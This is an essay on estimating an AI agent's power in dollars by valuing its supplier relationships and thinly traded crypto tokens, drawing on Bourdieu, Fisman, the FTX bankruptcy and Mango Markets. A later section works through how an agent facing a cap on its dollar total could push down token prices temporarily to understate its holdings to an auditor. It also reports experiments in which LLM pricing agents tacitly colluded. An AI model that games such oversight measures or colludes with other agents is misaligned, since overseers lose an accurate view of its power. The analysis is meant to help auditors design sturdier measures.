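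## Can contacts and trust be given a dollar value?

Unlike a stolen password, the example agent's relationship with the supplier's purchasing manager probably couldn't be sold. Suppose the manager waives rush fees and warns the agent when a part is about to run out, because the agent has paid on time for two years. A buyer would receive the manager's email address and old messages, but the manager would have no reason to do the buyer any favours, and might stop helping the agent too after hearing about the sale. So the relationship's selling price is close to zero, even if the favours save the agent hundreds of dollars a month.

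An AI agent's contacts may be slightly easier to sell than a person's. A buyer who took over the agent's email account, records and the program that writes its messages might fool a manager who helps the agent for some time. But if the manager helps only because of the firm behind the agent, the buyer would also have to keep acting for that firm.

### Turning money into relationships

In 1986 the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described a person's useful relationships as *social capital*, one of several forms of capital that people can convert into each other. He said a person's social capital depends on how many connections they can call on and how much capital each one has. By this measure, a purchasing manager who can hold back scarce parts is worth more to the agent than a clerk who can only look up an order, even if the clerk likes the agent better.

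Bourdieu argued that money can buy some things immediately, but a relationship must exist before it is needed. People build one through visits, gifts and favours, without asking for anything specific in return. The delay before a favour is returned matters because it turns a debt into gratitude. If the agent offered the manager $50 for each warning, it might get the warnings, but it would be buying a service (or paying a bribe), and the manager would owe it nothing afterwards. The agent also takes a risk by doing favours without a contract, since the manager may never return them.

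Bourdieu proposed labour time as the common measure for all these conversions, counting the time already invested in a form of capital and the time needed to convert it. This measures the time spent on a relationship, which can be very different from the relationship's value. Labour time is also an awkward measure for software, because the agent may need only seconds to write a friendly message, while the manager needs as long as ever to read it and decide whether to trust the sender.

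He also pointed out that someone who speaks for a group can use the whole group's social capital, which is far more than they contributed themselves. The example agent writes to the manager on behalf of a firm that places regular orders. If the firm replaced the agent with another program and the manager carried on as before, the relationship belonged to the firm. Its value should count towards the agent's dollar total only while the agent represents that firm.

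### Why trust is expensive to hurry

Barney's argument about competition for resources assumed that firms buy what they need. In 1989 the management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool replied that firms can't buy some of their most important assets, such as a reputation for quality or dealers' loyalty, and have to build them up over time. They compared such an asset to water in a bathtub. A firm can open the tap further at any time, but the level rises only gradually, and some water is always leaking out.

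Dierickx and Cool also argued that achieving the same result in less time usually costs more. For an invented example, suppose the agent can spend money on trial orders and samples to win over a new contact, and that spending x dollars in a month adds √x points of trust. The contact starts doing favours at 120 points. To get there in T months, the agent needs 120/T points a month, which cost (120/T)² dollars. The total is

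T × (120/T)² = 14,400/T.

The agent can therefore win the contact over for $1,200 in twelve months, $2,400 in six months or $14,400 in one month. Halving the time doubles the cost. The formula overstates what an agent in a hurry can buy, because some kinds of trust, such as a year's record of paying on time, can't be built faster at any price.

### What happens when a tie is about to end

Relationships have no market price, so economists estimate their value from what happens when one ends or seems likely to. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, Fisman (2001) studied Indonesian companies with ties to President Suharto. Rumours about Suharto's health reached the Jakarta stock market six times between 1995 and 1997. A consulting firm had rated the country's 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections, which gave Fisman ratings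 for 79 listed companies.

In all six episodes, the shares of better-connected companies did worse, by between 0.24 and 0.95 percentage points for each step on the scale. The difference was larger when the whole market fell further. If the news makes the market fall by D percent, after allowing for movements elsewhere in Asia, Fisman's estimates imply a difference per step of about

0.19 + 0.28 × D.

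Investment bankers in Jakarta told Fisman that the market would probably fall by 20 percent if Suharto died suddenly. A fall of that size implies a difference of 5.8 points for each step in connectedness, or about 23 points over the four steps between the least and most connected companies. Fisman cautions that this estimate goes far beyond the rumours he observed.

Fisman's figure is what the connections are worth to shareholders after the company has paid to maintain them. He notes that a well-connected company may have to spend so much on seeking favours that it earns no more than its competitors. A connection could therefore let a company do a great deal and still add little to its share price. An auditor measuring power would need to know what the connection makes possible before subtracting those costs.

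Fisman, Fisman and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney*, looked for a similar effect in the United States. They examined how the share prices of companies with personal ties to Dick Cheney responded to his heart attacks, his surprise selection as George W. Bush's running mate, and changes in the chances of a Bush victory in 2000 and of war in Iraq. In every case, they estimated the value of the ties as zero, with little uncertainty. They attribute this to American institutions, which they say prevent companies from profiting through personal ties to senior officials.

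Other research on American companies has reached different results. A study published by the Cato Institute found that share prices rose by about 0.9 percent more than expected in the 51 days around executives' meetings with White House officials, and by no significant amount when the visit was cancelled. By contrast, in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues used close elections to compare companies whose directors had university ties to members of Congress, and found that a tie to a winner reduced the company's value by 2.65 percent. The value of knowing a politician thus depends on who the politician is and what they are free to do, so an auditor can't apply an average from one country or office to an agent's contacts.

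### What a lobbyist loses

A share price covers everything a company does. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) looks instead at individuals with contacts. It measures how revenue changed for lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress when that member left office. To separate the effect of losing the contact from changes in the parties' fortunes, it compares them with lobbyists whose former employers were in the same party and chamber and stayed in office.

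"Revolving Door Lobbyists" reports that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost an average of 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. The fall was immediate, and according to the working-paper version, revenue was still down 20 percent three years later. At the median revenue of $760,000 a year, the loss was about $182,000 a year. At that rate, a tie to a senator with three years left in office would be worth about $546,000 in revenue, compared with $182,000 if the senator had one year left.

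The loss depended on how powerful the contact was, as Bourdieu's account would predict. Lobbyists lost 36 percent of their revenue when the departing senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31 percent when the senator sat on the Appropriations Committee, but had no significant loss when the senator sat on neither. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues call political connections a "perishable asset". The lobbyist still has the same skills and contacts after the senator leaves office, but the senator can no longer vote on bills.

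The study behind the $182,000 figure counts the full value of every contract a lobbyist works on, not the lobbyist's own income, so a $40,000 contract with four lobbyists counts as $40,000 for each. This makes sense for measuring what one tie adds to the contract, but adding up the four figures would give $160,000 for a $40,000 contract. An auditor could make the same mistake with several AI agents that deal with one customer, by crediting each agent with the whole account and adding up the results.

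The study also has no direct evidence of what clients got for their money. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020), a later paper that shares two authors with the study, measured the gain to lobbying firms. It found that a firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when former congressional officials joined without registering as lobbyists.

This method would suit an AI agent even better than a lobbyist, because an operator can run an experiment instead of waiting for a contact to leave. It can run two copies of the agent, have one order parts through a familiar contact and the other through the supplier's public order form, and compare what they pay. Nobody could do this with Suharto's allies or a senator's former staff. The difference in price would be the value of the tie to whoever controls the agent's budget, which is the figure to include in the dollar total.

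### Are close contacts the most useful?

Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn ran experiments that randomly varied how its software recommended new connections to more than 20 million members, so that some formed more weak ties and others more strong ones. Researchers from LinkedIn and several American universities then counted how often a member later moved to a company where a new connection already worked.

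They measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was how often the two people exchanged messages, and the other was how much their networks overlapped. If one person has D₁ connections, the other has D₂, and they share M of them, the overlap is

M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2),

where the 2 removes the two people themselves. For example, two connected people with 101 connections each, ten of them shared, have an overlap of 10/190, or about 5 percent.

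The random variation showed that weaker ties led to more job moves, although a simple correlation had suggested that strong ties did. Connections who rarely exchanged messages with the member helped most. Having more mutual connections helped only up to about ten, after which the chance of a job move fell. The usual explanation is that close friends tend to know the same things, while a distant acquaintance hears about jobs that the member doesn't.

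The experiments measured how a tie benefited the person who held it, in jobs rather than dollars. An agent isn't looking for a job, but it may need to know which supplier has spare stock or which customer is unhappy. If the same reasoning applies, its 201st contact at one company might tell it nothing new, while a single contact at another could be very useful. Multiplying the number of contacts by an average value would miss this difference. It would also miss favours, such as setting aside scarce parts, which a distant acquaintance may be less willing to do.

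### Can an AI agent make contacts more cheaply?

A person has time to maintain only so many relationships. An agent with enough compute can write to thousands of people at once and remember what each of them said, so maintaining each relationship could cost it far less. A one-year record of prompt payment still takes a year to build, but an agent that runs more copies of itself can build hundreds of these records at once.

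An AI agent may also be good at making a first impression. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which an AI system or a person tried to persuade 6,923 people in text conversations. On policy questions, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

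In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who talked to professional canvassers gave an average of 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages. Because donations were capped at £1, the experiment compares persuasiveness but can't show whether either method would make money for a charity.

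The advantage came largely from speed. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with eight hours of coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false.

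These methods may be less useful for gaining a supplier's trust, because a purchasing manager eventually finds out whether the agent pays. Their effect on opinions also mostly faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In Dierickx and Cool's terms, a single conversation adds briefly to a stock, and most of what it adds is then lost. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effect of repeated conversations would last longer.

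The participants were strangers to the persuaders and had agreed to take part in a paid study. Outside a study, an agent first has to get past spam filters, identity checks and a busy person's habit of ignoring unknown senders. If every firm's agent starts writing friendly messages to the same purchasing manager, the manager's attention becomes the scarce resource, and the low cost of sending messages won't make it easier to get.

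People may also withdraw when they learn they are dealing with software. Participants in the experiments weren't told whether their partner was human. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so they consider the evidence for this effect weak so far. But accepting an argument from a machine is different from doing it a favour. The purchasing manager might find the agent's arguments sound and still refuse to set aside parts for it.

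Some people become attached to AI systems that they know are AI systems. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a popular ChatGPT model, with GPT-5, and so many users objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. These users were a kind of contact that GPT-4o had gained without buying anything. But the decision still belonged to OpenAI, which withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite further protests. It would also be hard to count the users' loyalty as any one agent's asset, because they were attached to a model that ran in many copies.

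### Two values for one supplier

The example agent's relationship with the purchasing manager can be valued in two ways. The example assumes that the manager's favours save the agent $500 a month after the cost of keeping in touch, and that the agent controls the savings. The firm's contract with the supplier has 24 months left, after which no relationship there will be useful.

Losing the relationship today and never replacing it would cost the agent 24 × $500 = $12,000. This calculation uses the income method, as the lobbying study did.

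The alternative is to estimate the cost of building the same relationship with another manager at the supplier. Under the trust formula above, the agent could do this for $1,200 over twelve months. But it would go without the favours during that time, which would cost it another $6,000. It could spend more to finish sooner, as the table shows.

| Months to rebuild | Spending | Savings lost in the meantime | Total loss |
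|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $1,200 | $6,000 | $7,200 |
| 6 | $2,400 | $3,000 | $5,400 |
| 5 | $2,880 | $2,500 | $5,380 |
| 3 | $4,800 | $1,500 | $6,300 |
| 1 | $14,400 | $500 | $14,900 |

The cheapest plan for rebuilding the relationship takes five months, so losing it would cost the agent $5,380. Rebuilding it within a month would cost more than doing without it.

The estimates differ because they assume different things about what the agent can do next. The $12,000 estimate assumes that it can never find another friendly manager, and the $1,200 estimate assumes that it can wait a year for one at no cost. Adding them to the agent's dollar total of $57,520 gives $69,520 and $58,720, while the best plan gives $62,900.

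If there is a 50 percent chance that the new manager will refuse to do favours for an AI agent, and the agent finds this out only at the end, it should spend less and take longer. The best plan takes eight months and costs $1,800, plus $4,000 in lost savings. If the manager refuses, the agent also loses the remaining 16 months of savings, worth $8,000, which adds $4,000 to the expected loss. The existing relationship is therefore worth $9,800 to the agent. Distrust of AI systems makes new contacts harder to gain, so a contact who already trusts the agent is worth more to it.

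Better persuasion has the opposite effect. If the agent could earn twice as much trust for the same monthly spending, it would need only a quarter of the money for any given schedule. Its best plan would take three months and cost $1,200, plus $1,500 in lost savings, so the relationship would be worth $2,700. An auditor using this method would cut the agent's total by $2,680, even though the agent would have the same contact and could win over new ones more easily.

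## What is a holding worth in a thin market?

The example agent's dollar total includes its 20,000 crypto tokens at $1 each, the price of their last trade. A *thin market* has so few trades or traders that the last price is a poor guide to the next one. The last price may be out of date, and even a current price may apply only to a small sale.

### Old prices and wide gaps

Suppose the token last traded on 1 September, and its developers abandoned the project two days later. An auditor who looks up the price on 10 September will find a *stale* price of $1, although anyone who has read the news would offer much less. Good news can also make a price stale, and the total is then too low. Stale prices look reassuringly steady, because a token's price doesn't change while nobody is trading it.

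When trading is rare, the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices also widens. In a busy market a dealer can resell a token within minutes, but in a thin one the dealer may have to hold it for weeks while its value changes. Dealers also lose money to people who know more than they do. Suppose a dealer can normally resell a token for $1, but one seller in ten knows that it is about to fall to $0.50. The dealer breaks even by paying

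0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $0.50 = $0.95.

If most ordinary traders leave and half of the remaining sellers have inside knowledge, the break-even price falls to $0.75. Some buyers will also know that the token is about to rise, so the dealer charges more than $1 when selling.

### How accountants value thinly traded assets

Companies in many countries follow the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement*, which defines *fair value* as the price an owner would receive in an orderly sale on the valuation date. A forced sale doesn't count. The standard sorts the evidence for that price into three levels.

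| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quoted price for an identical asset in an active market | A share that trades all day on a large exchange |
| 2 | Other evidence that outsiders can observe, such as the price of a similar asset or a price from an inactive market | The last trade in the example agent's token |
| 3 | Estimates based on evidence that outsiders can't observe | A forecast of what an unlisted company will earn |

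Signs that trading has fallen sharply include few recent deals, a wide gap between buying and selling prices, quotes that differ widely between dealers, and little public information (a common problem with compute). A company may then have to adjust an out-of-date price, though under the standard, low activity alone doesn't prove that a price is wrong.

IFRS 13 and the matching US standard, ASC 820, forbid companies from discounting a holding for its size at any of the three levels. Accountants call this discount a *blockage factor*. At Level 1, a company must multiply the quoted price by the quantity it holds, even if it holds more than the market could absorb in a normal day.

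In its published reasons, the IFRS Foundation treats selling a large block at once as the holder's decision, not a feature of the asset. A company that accepts a lower price to sell quickly should record the loss when it sells. Some respondents to the draft rule objected that investors don't normally sell a holding one share at a time. The standard-setters replied that their project covered how to measure fair value, not what to measure.

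The ban makes accounts easier to compare. If 200 investors each own 100 tokens priced at $1, their accounts show a total of $20,000, the same as the accounts of one investor who owns all 20,000 tokens. With a discount for size, an investor who bought out the other 199 would report a loss even though the tokens hadn't changed. The discount would also depend on how quickly managers said they planned to sell, which outsiders couldn't check.

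If an operator wants to know how much cash an agent could raise, the size of the holding matters a great deal, because it determines how far the agent's own sales would push down the price.

### Selling into a trading pool

*Price impact* is the change in price caused by a trader's own buying or selling. An auditor usually has to estimate it, but for some crypto tokens can calculate it exactly. These tokens trade in an automated pool, a program that holds tokens and cash and trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. Under a common formula, the number of tokens in the pool, x, times the number of dollars, y, stays constant (ignoring fees):

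x × y = k.

Suppose the example agent's only market is a pool of 20,000 tokens and $20,000, so k is 400 million. For a very small trade, the price is y/x, or $1. If the agent sells s tokens, the pool must hold k/(x + s) dollars afterwards, so the agent receives

y − k/(x + s) = y × s/(x + s).

Selling all 20,000 tokens brings in $20,000 × 20,000/40,000 = $10,000. The pool then holds 40,000 tokens and $10,000, so the price has fallen to $0.25.

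| Tokens sold | Value at $1 each | Cash received | Average price | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $200 | $198 | $0.99 | $0.98 |
| 2,000 | $2,000 | $1,818 | $0.91 | $0.83 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $6,667 | $0.67 | $0.44 |
| 20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 200,000 | $200,000 | $18,182 | $0.09 | $0.01 |

The market price is about 1 percent higher than what the agent would get per token, on average, if it sold 200 tokens, and twice what it would get if it sold 20,000. The agent can't get more than the $20,000 in the pool, however many tokens it has.

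Splitting the sale doesn't help unless new buyers arrive. The first 10,000 tokens bring in $6,667 and the next 10,000 only $3,333, which adds up to the same $10,000. If other people buy enough tokens in between to return the pool to its starting point, the second half also brings in $6,667, for a total of $13,333.

Buying b tokens costs y × b/(x − b), so 10,000 tokens would cost $20,000, or $2 each. The agent could never buy all 20,000 tokens in the pool, because the price rises without limit as the pool runs out. If its operator confiscated its tokens, the agent couldn't replace them all from this pool. The $20,000 in its dollar total is therefore twice the tokens' liquidation value and far below their replacement cost.

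The liquidation value of everything the agent holds also depends on its chip time. If it can resell all 5,840 hours at $2 each, it can raise

$20,000 + $11,680 + $10,000 = $41,680,

which is 28 percent less than its dollar total of $57,520.

### How far do sales move prices in other markets?

Most markets have no fixed formula, so economists have to model price impact. In 1985 the American economist Albert Kyle described a market in which dealers see the total of all orders but not who placed them. Some traders know what the asset is really worth, and others trade for unrelated reasons. A large net sale might come from someone with bad news, so dealers lower the price in proportion to its size:

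price change = λ × net order.

In the simplest version of the model, λ is half the uncertainty about the asset's value divided by the typical volume of uninformed trading. If that volume halves, each order moves the price twice as far.

Small sales into the trading pool follow a rule like Kyle's, with the price falling by about $0.0001 per token. The rule correctly predicts a price of $0.98 after a sale of 200 tokens, but it fails for large sales, since it predicts a price of minus $1 after a sale of 20,000.

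Real markets show a similar limit. Itkin (2026) notes in *Stochastic portfolio theory with price impact* that a model in which price impact is proportional to trade size fits small trades well, but the impact of larger trades grows more slowly than their size. He also warns that a holder's own purchases can inflate a portfolio's market value, and that the cost becomes apparent only when the holder sells.

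For larger trades, researchers often use the *square-root law*, which *The "double" square-root law* (2025) states as

average price impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V).

Q is the size of the order, V is the day's trading volume, σ is the daily volatility (the size of a typical day's price movement), and Y is a constant. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

The most thorough test is Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), which used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated each trader's run of consecutive purchases, or of consecutive sales, as one large order. For each stock, they estimated the exponent on Q, which should be 0.5 under the law. The average over 2,299 estimates was 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected for a bias in their method. When they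 estimated the exponent separately for each of 1,293 active traders, the average was 0.493.

Y averaged 0.84 across the stocks. If a stock has a daily volatility of 2 percent, selling 1 percent of a day's volume should therefore lower its price by about 0.84 × 2% × √0.01 = 0.17 percent.

Sato and Kanazawa included only stocks with more than 100,000 of these large orders, so their result applies to busy markets. Tests of the square-root law have mostly covered orders from a small fraction of 1 percent to about 10 percent of a day's volume. Price impact is proportional to order size only for the smallest orders.

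The agent's holding could be far outside both ranges. If 1,000 tokens trade on a typical day, the agent holds 20 days' volume, which is 200 times the largest orders in most tests. With a daily volatility of 10 percent, the square-root law would predict that selling everything lowers the price by roughly a third, compared with 75 percent in the trading pool.

### FTX's tokens

FTX was a large crypto exchange that filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. That spring, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had explained in an interview how to make money from a worthless token. The US District Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* summarises his method: create a token, keep almost all of it off the market, let a small fraction trade, and borrow against the rest. If someone creates a million tokens and sells 30,000 of them at $1 each, the other 970,000 have a market value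 of $970,000 at that price, although buyers have spent only $30,000.

The day before its bankruptcy, FTX had nearly $9 billion in liabilities, according to a balance sheet it had shown investors. BNN Bloomberg reports that the balance sheet listed $900 million of liquid assets, $5.5 billion of "less liquid" ones and $3.2 billion of "illiquid" ones. The assets add up to $9.6 billion, so on paper FTX could pay everyone.

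FTX's largest asset was $2.2 billion of a token called Serum (SRM), according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trading’s Liabilities Dwarfed Liquid Assets, FT Says* (2022). Two days later, The Daily Hodl (2022), a crypto news site, gave Serum's market capitalisation as $72 million. Market capitalisation normally counts only tokens in circulation, so FTX valued its holding at about 30 times the worth of all the Serum that people could trade. Falling prices may explain part of the gap, since FTX's thinly traded tokens had lost about half their value in less than a week, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

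FTX and its affiliates held over 95 percent of all SRM tokens, over 97 percent of OXY and over 99 percent of MAPS. At market prices, these three tokens made up 53 percent of the companies' assets. Only about 3 percent of the supply traded freely. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* describes daily trading as unusually low, which left the market little capacity to absorb sales.

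Three groups of creditors claimed tokens that FTX held for them, which they valued at more than $800 million in total. Experts on both sides agreed that multiplying price by quantity overvalued the tokens, but disagreed about the discount.

| Estimate | Tokens considered | Method | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howell, for FTX | All of FTX's holdings | A price impact model that Kyle later developed with Anna Obizhaeva | MAPS and OXY 100%, SRM 58% |
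| Konstantinidis, for two creditor groups | The creditors' own | Gradual sale of up to 10% of daily volume | 36% to 46% |
| Gkatzimas, for the third group | That group's own | Howell's model, with futures trading added to the volume | SRM about 12% |
| The court's ruling | All of FTX's holdings | A gradual-sale method with Howell's assumptions | MAPS 100%, OXY 99.9%, SRM 18.6% |

Howell and Gkatzimas used the same model, but her discount for SRM was nearly five times his because they entered different holdings and trading volumes. Konstantinidis assumed that daily trading in MAPS and OXY would grow by 850 percent in the first year. His case for selling gradually also conflicts with *The "double" square-root law*, which finds that an order's impact doesn't depend on how long the trader takes to complete it. However, that paper's evidence comes from shares in Tokyo, not from sales of thinly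 traded tokens over several years.

The court agreed with FTX that an estimate had to allow for the sale of everything FTX held. It ruled in June 2024, according to the law firm Steptoe, and the US District Court for the District of Delaware later upheld its figures for MAPS and OXY. The SRM figure is harder to explain, because the court settled on 18.6 percent even though FTX held almost all of the supply and Howell's alternative estimates went as high as 99 percent. An auditor therefore can't work out a discount just from an agent's share of a token's supply.

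Fortune (2022) reported that FTX's balance sheet valued its MAPS tokens at over $600 million. Blockworks' *Judge approves FTX bankruptcy plan* explains that the plan paid creditors according to crypto prices in November 2022. After a 100 percent discount, a claim to MAPS tokens was worth nothing. Creditors as a whole did much better, because FTX raised billions of dollars from its other assets, including shares in the AI company Anthropic.

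Many of FTX's tokens were also locked, meaning a contract prevented their sale for months or years. Howell applied a separate discount for this. Accounting rules allow a discount for a restriction on sale if buyers would care about it, but not for the size of a holding. If MAPS had traded in an active market, FTX could have reported its unlocked tokens at the full market price.

Howell found that selling FTX's holdings would lower the average price by more than 10 percent for only 71 of the 1,321 digital assets and currencies she valued. Analysis Group's *Digital Asset Valuation* contrasts FTX's Bitcoin, a modest holding in a huge market, with its Solana tokens, which might need a discount because FTX held so many, even though they traded in a fairly busy market. Price times quantity can therefore be accurate for most assets on a list but still give a very misleading total if the few exceptions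 are the largest holdings.

### An AI chatbot's wallet

Crypto traders have also given tokens to Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot created by Andy Ayrey that became popular on social media in 2024. That October, its crypto wallet contained 1.93 million GOAT tokens, worth about $635,000 at market prices, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024).

Less than two weeks after GOAT's launch, its price had risen 16-fold and the wallet held more than 300 kinds of token, most with no real value, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*. People sent tokens there to advertise them to anyone looking at the famous wallet. If an auditor valued each gift at its last price, strangers could add millions of dollars to an agent's total while spending almost nothing.

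The tokens may not belong in the chatbot's total. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed the wallet himself, and adds that the chatbot could only write text, not trade. If Ayrey controlled the tokens, they belonged in his total.

In January 2025, 15 million tokens called Fartcoin left the wallet in a private deal. CryptoRank reports that the buyer was expected to hold them for the long term, so that a rapid sale wouldn't crash the market. At the $1.45 price it quotes, the tokens had a market value of about $21.8 million. A buyer who can't resell freely would normally pay less than the market price, so Truth Terminal's side probably received less.

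### Assets that are useful but can't be sold

An asset that nobody can sell may still be fully useful to its holder. If the example agent's chip contract forbids resale, its 5,840 hours have a liquidation value of zero, and the most cash the agent can raise falls from $41,680 to $30,000. But the agent can still use every hour, and would have to pay $17,520 to rent the same amount of time.

An asset's *value in use* is accountants' term for the cash a company expects from keeping and using it. The IFRS Foundation treats this as separate from fair value. When measuring fair value, a company that keeps an asset idle so that competitors can't use it must still value the asset at what it would be worth to other buyers in its most valuable use. If an agent rented the last available chips to stop a competitor from training a model, fair value would leave out what the agent gained by blocking the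 competitor.

When accountants check whether an asset has lost value, they compare its recorded value with the higher of its value in use and its sale price minus selling costs, because the owner can choose to use it or sell it. The agent may have a similar choice with its tokens. Suppose each token pays for a database search that would otherwise cost $1. If the agent needs 20,000 searches, the tokens are worth $20,000 to it, even though it could sell them for only $10,000. If it needs only 5,000, it does best to keep 5,000 tokens and sell the other 15,000 to the pool for $8,571, so the holding is worth $13,571.

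## Can the agent lower its dollar total without giving up power?

FTX gained from a high valuation of its tokens. An AI agent has the opposite incentive if its operator limits its dollar total or its training subtracts part of that total from its reward. The agent then benefits whenever the total falls, even if it can do as much as before.

The agent could lower its total without giving up power by pushing down the price of something it holds, or by exchanging things the auditor counts in full for things the auditor counts at a low price or not at all. Neither method requires the agent to hide anything, so an auditor who sees every holding and values each at the correct market price could still record a fall in power that didn't happen.

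### Selling to lower a price

If the example agent sells 2,000 of its 20,000 tokens to the trading pool, it receives about $1,818 and the price falls from $1 to about $0.83. An auditor who checks at that moment finds

18,000 × $0.826 + $1,818 ≈ $16,700

instead of $20,000. The agent can then buy the 2,000 tokens back for the same $1,818, which returns the price to $1. If the pool charges a fee of 0.3 percent on each trade (an assumption), selling and buying back costs about $11.

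| Tokens sold | Price afterwards | Measured value of tokens and proceeds | Fees for selling and buying back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 2,000 | $0.83 | $16,694 | $11 |
| 10,000 | $0.44 | $11,111 | $40 |
| 20,000 | $0.25 | $10,000 | $60 |

In every row, the agent could raise at most $10,000 in cash from its tokens, ignoring fees. So if the auditor wants the liquidation value, the lower figures are more accurate than the $20,000. But if the agent needs the tokens to pay for 20,000 database searches, they are worth $20,000 to it as soon as it has bought them back, and a check just before then could have missed up to half of that value.

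Other traders make this riskier, because anyone who thinks the token is worth $1 can buy it while the price is lower. If their buying brings the price back to $1 before the agent buys back its 2,000 tokens, the agent pays $2,222 for them and loses $404 on top of the fees. In a busy market, such buyers would arrive quickly, and a sale of this size would barely move the price.

An auditor can make this harder by using a 30-day average price. One day at $0.83 and 29 days at $1 average about $0.994, so selling 2,000 tokens lowers the measured value by only about $290 instead of $3,300. The agent would have to keep the price at $0.83 all month to bring the average down to that level. If other traders restore the price every day, the agent has to sell another 2,000 tokens each day and runs out after ten days.

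Averaging helps much less if nobody else trades. The agent can sell 2,000 tokens once, do without them for a month and buy them back, still for about $11 in fees. An average is also slow to reflect real news. If the token's price halves overnight, a 30-day average will overstate it for most of the following month.

### The Mango Markets case

In 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, moved a price to raise a valuation rather than lower it. He drove up prices on Mango Markets, a crypto exchange run by automated programs, and then took about $110 million from it. Prosecutors said, "The more he pumped, the more he could steal," according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. His lawyers called it a legal trading strategy that the exchange's rules allowed.

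A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the fraud and manipulation convictions in May 2025 and acquitted him of a third charge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). The Justice Department then had to decide whether to prosecute him again on the fraud and manipulation charges.

The ruling does not make this kind of trading legal. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors brought the case in the wrong place. They relied on a vendor's staff in Manhattan, who helped detect the trades, and on an investor in Poughkeepsie who tried and failed to withdraw tokens. The judge held that neither was an essential part of the alleged crimes. On the third charge, wire fraud, he also found no material misrepresentation.

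Law360's *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud* (2025) adds that the design of Mango's software did not settle whether Eisenberg's trades on other platforms were lawful. The court judged those trades by their effect on the wider market.

The case shows that one trader can move a thinly traded price far enough, for long enough, to change what someone is allowed to do under a valuation. It is weaker evidence about how hard an agent would work for a low valuation, because Eisenberg gained $110 million, while an agent that lowers its dollar total gains only more room under its limit or a smaller penalty. Pushing a price up takes cash, but an agent that wants to push it down needs some of the asset to sell, so the agents best placed to lower a price are those that already hold a lot of the asset.

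### Can AI systems influence prices?

AI systems can also affect prices without setting out to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, and the instructions did not mention cooperation. The agents could communicate only through the prices they set.

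In this market, ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 agents with two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times, and the agents priced above the competitive level under both. The average price was 1.69 when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit instead, prices were higher and total profits came close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues reran the second version with GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79.

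They also tested why prices stayed high by going back to an early round of a finished run, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and letting it choose a price again. It charged 0.039 more on average, about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by almost the same amount.

An auditor who valued the firms' goods at GPT-5.2's prices would get a figure 22 percent above the competitive one. An agent with a limit on its total would want a figure below it, and a second experiment in the same paper is closer to that case. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, so competition should push the winning bid up to the item's full value.

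Agents whose instructions pointed out that lower bids mean higher profits often bid well below what the item was worth to them. Each of the two bidders made an average profit of 11.5 percent of that value. Only one bidder wins each auction, so the winner must have paid about 77 percent of the value on average, and the auction price would understate what the item was worth to either bidder. When the instructions instead pointed out that higher bids win more often, agents bid close to the full value.

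Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied a simulated financial market instead. Two trading programs were given an asset's true value, while other participants traded for reasons unrelated to that value. The programs used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much profit each action brings in each situation and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. If both traded heavily on their information, the price would move towards the true value and their profits would shrink.

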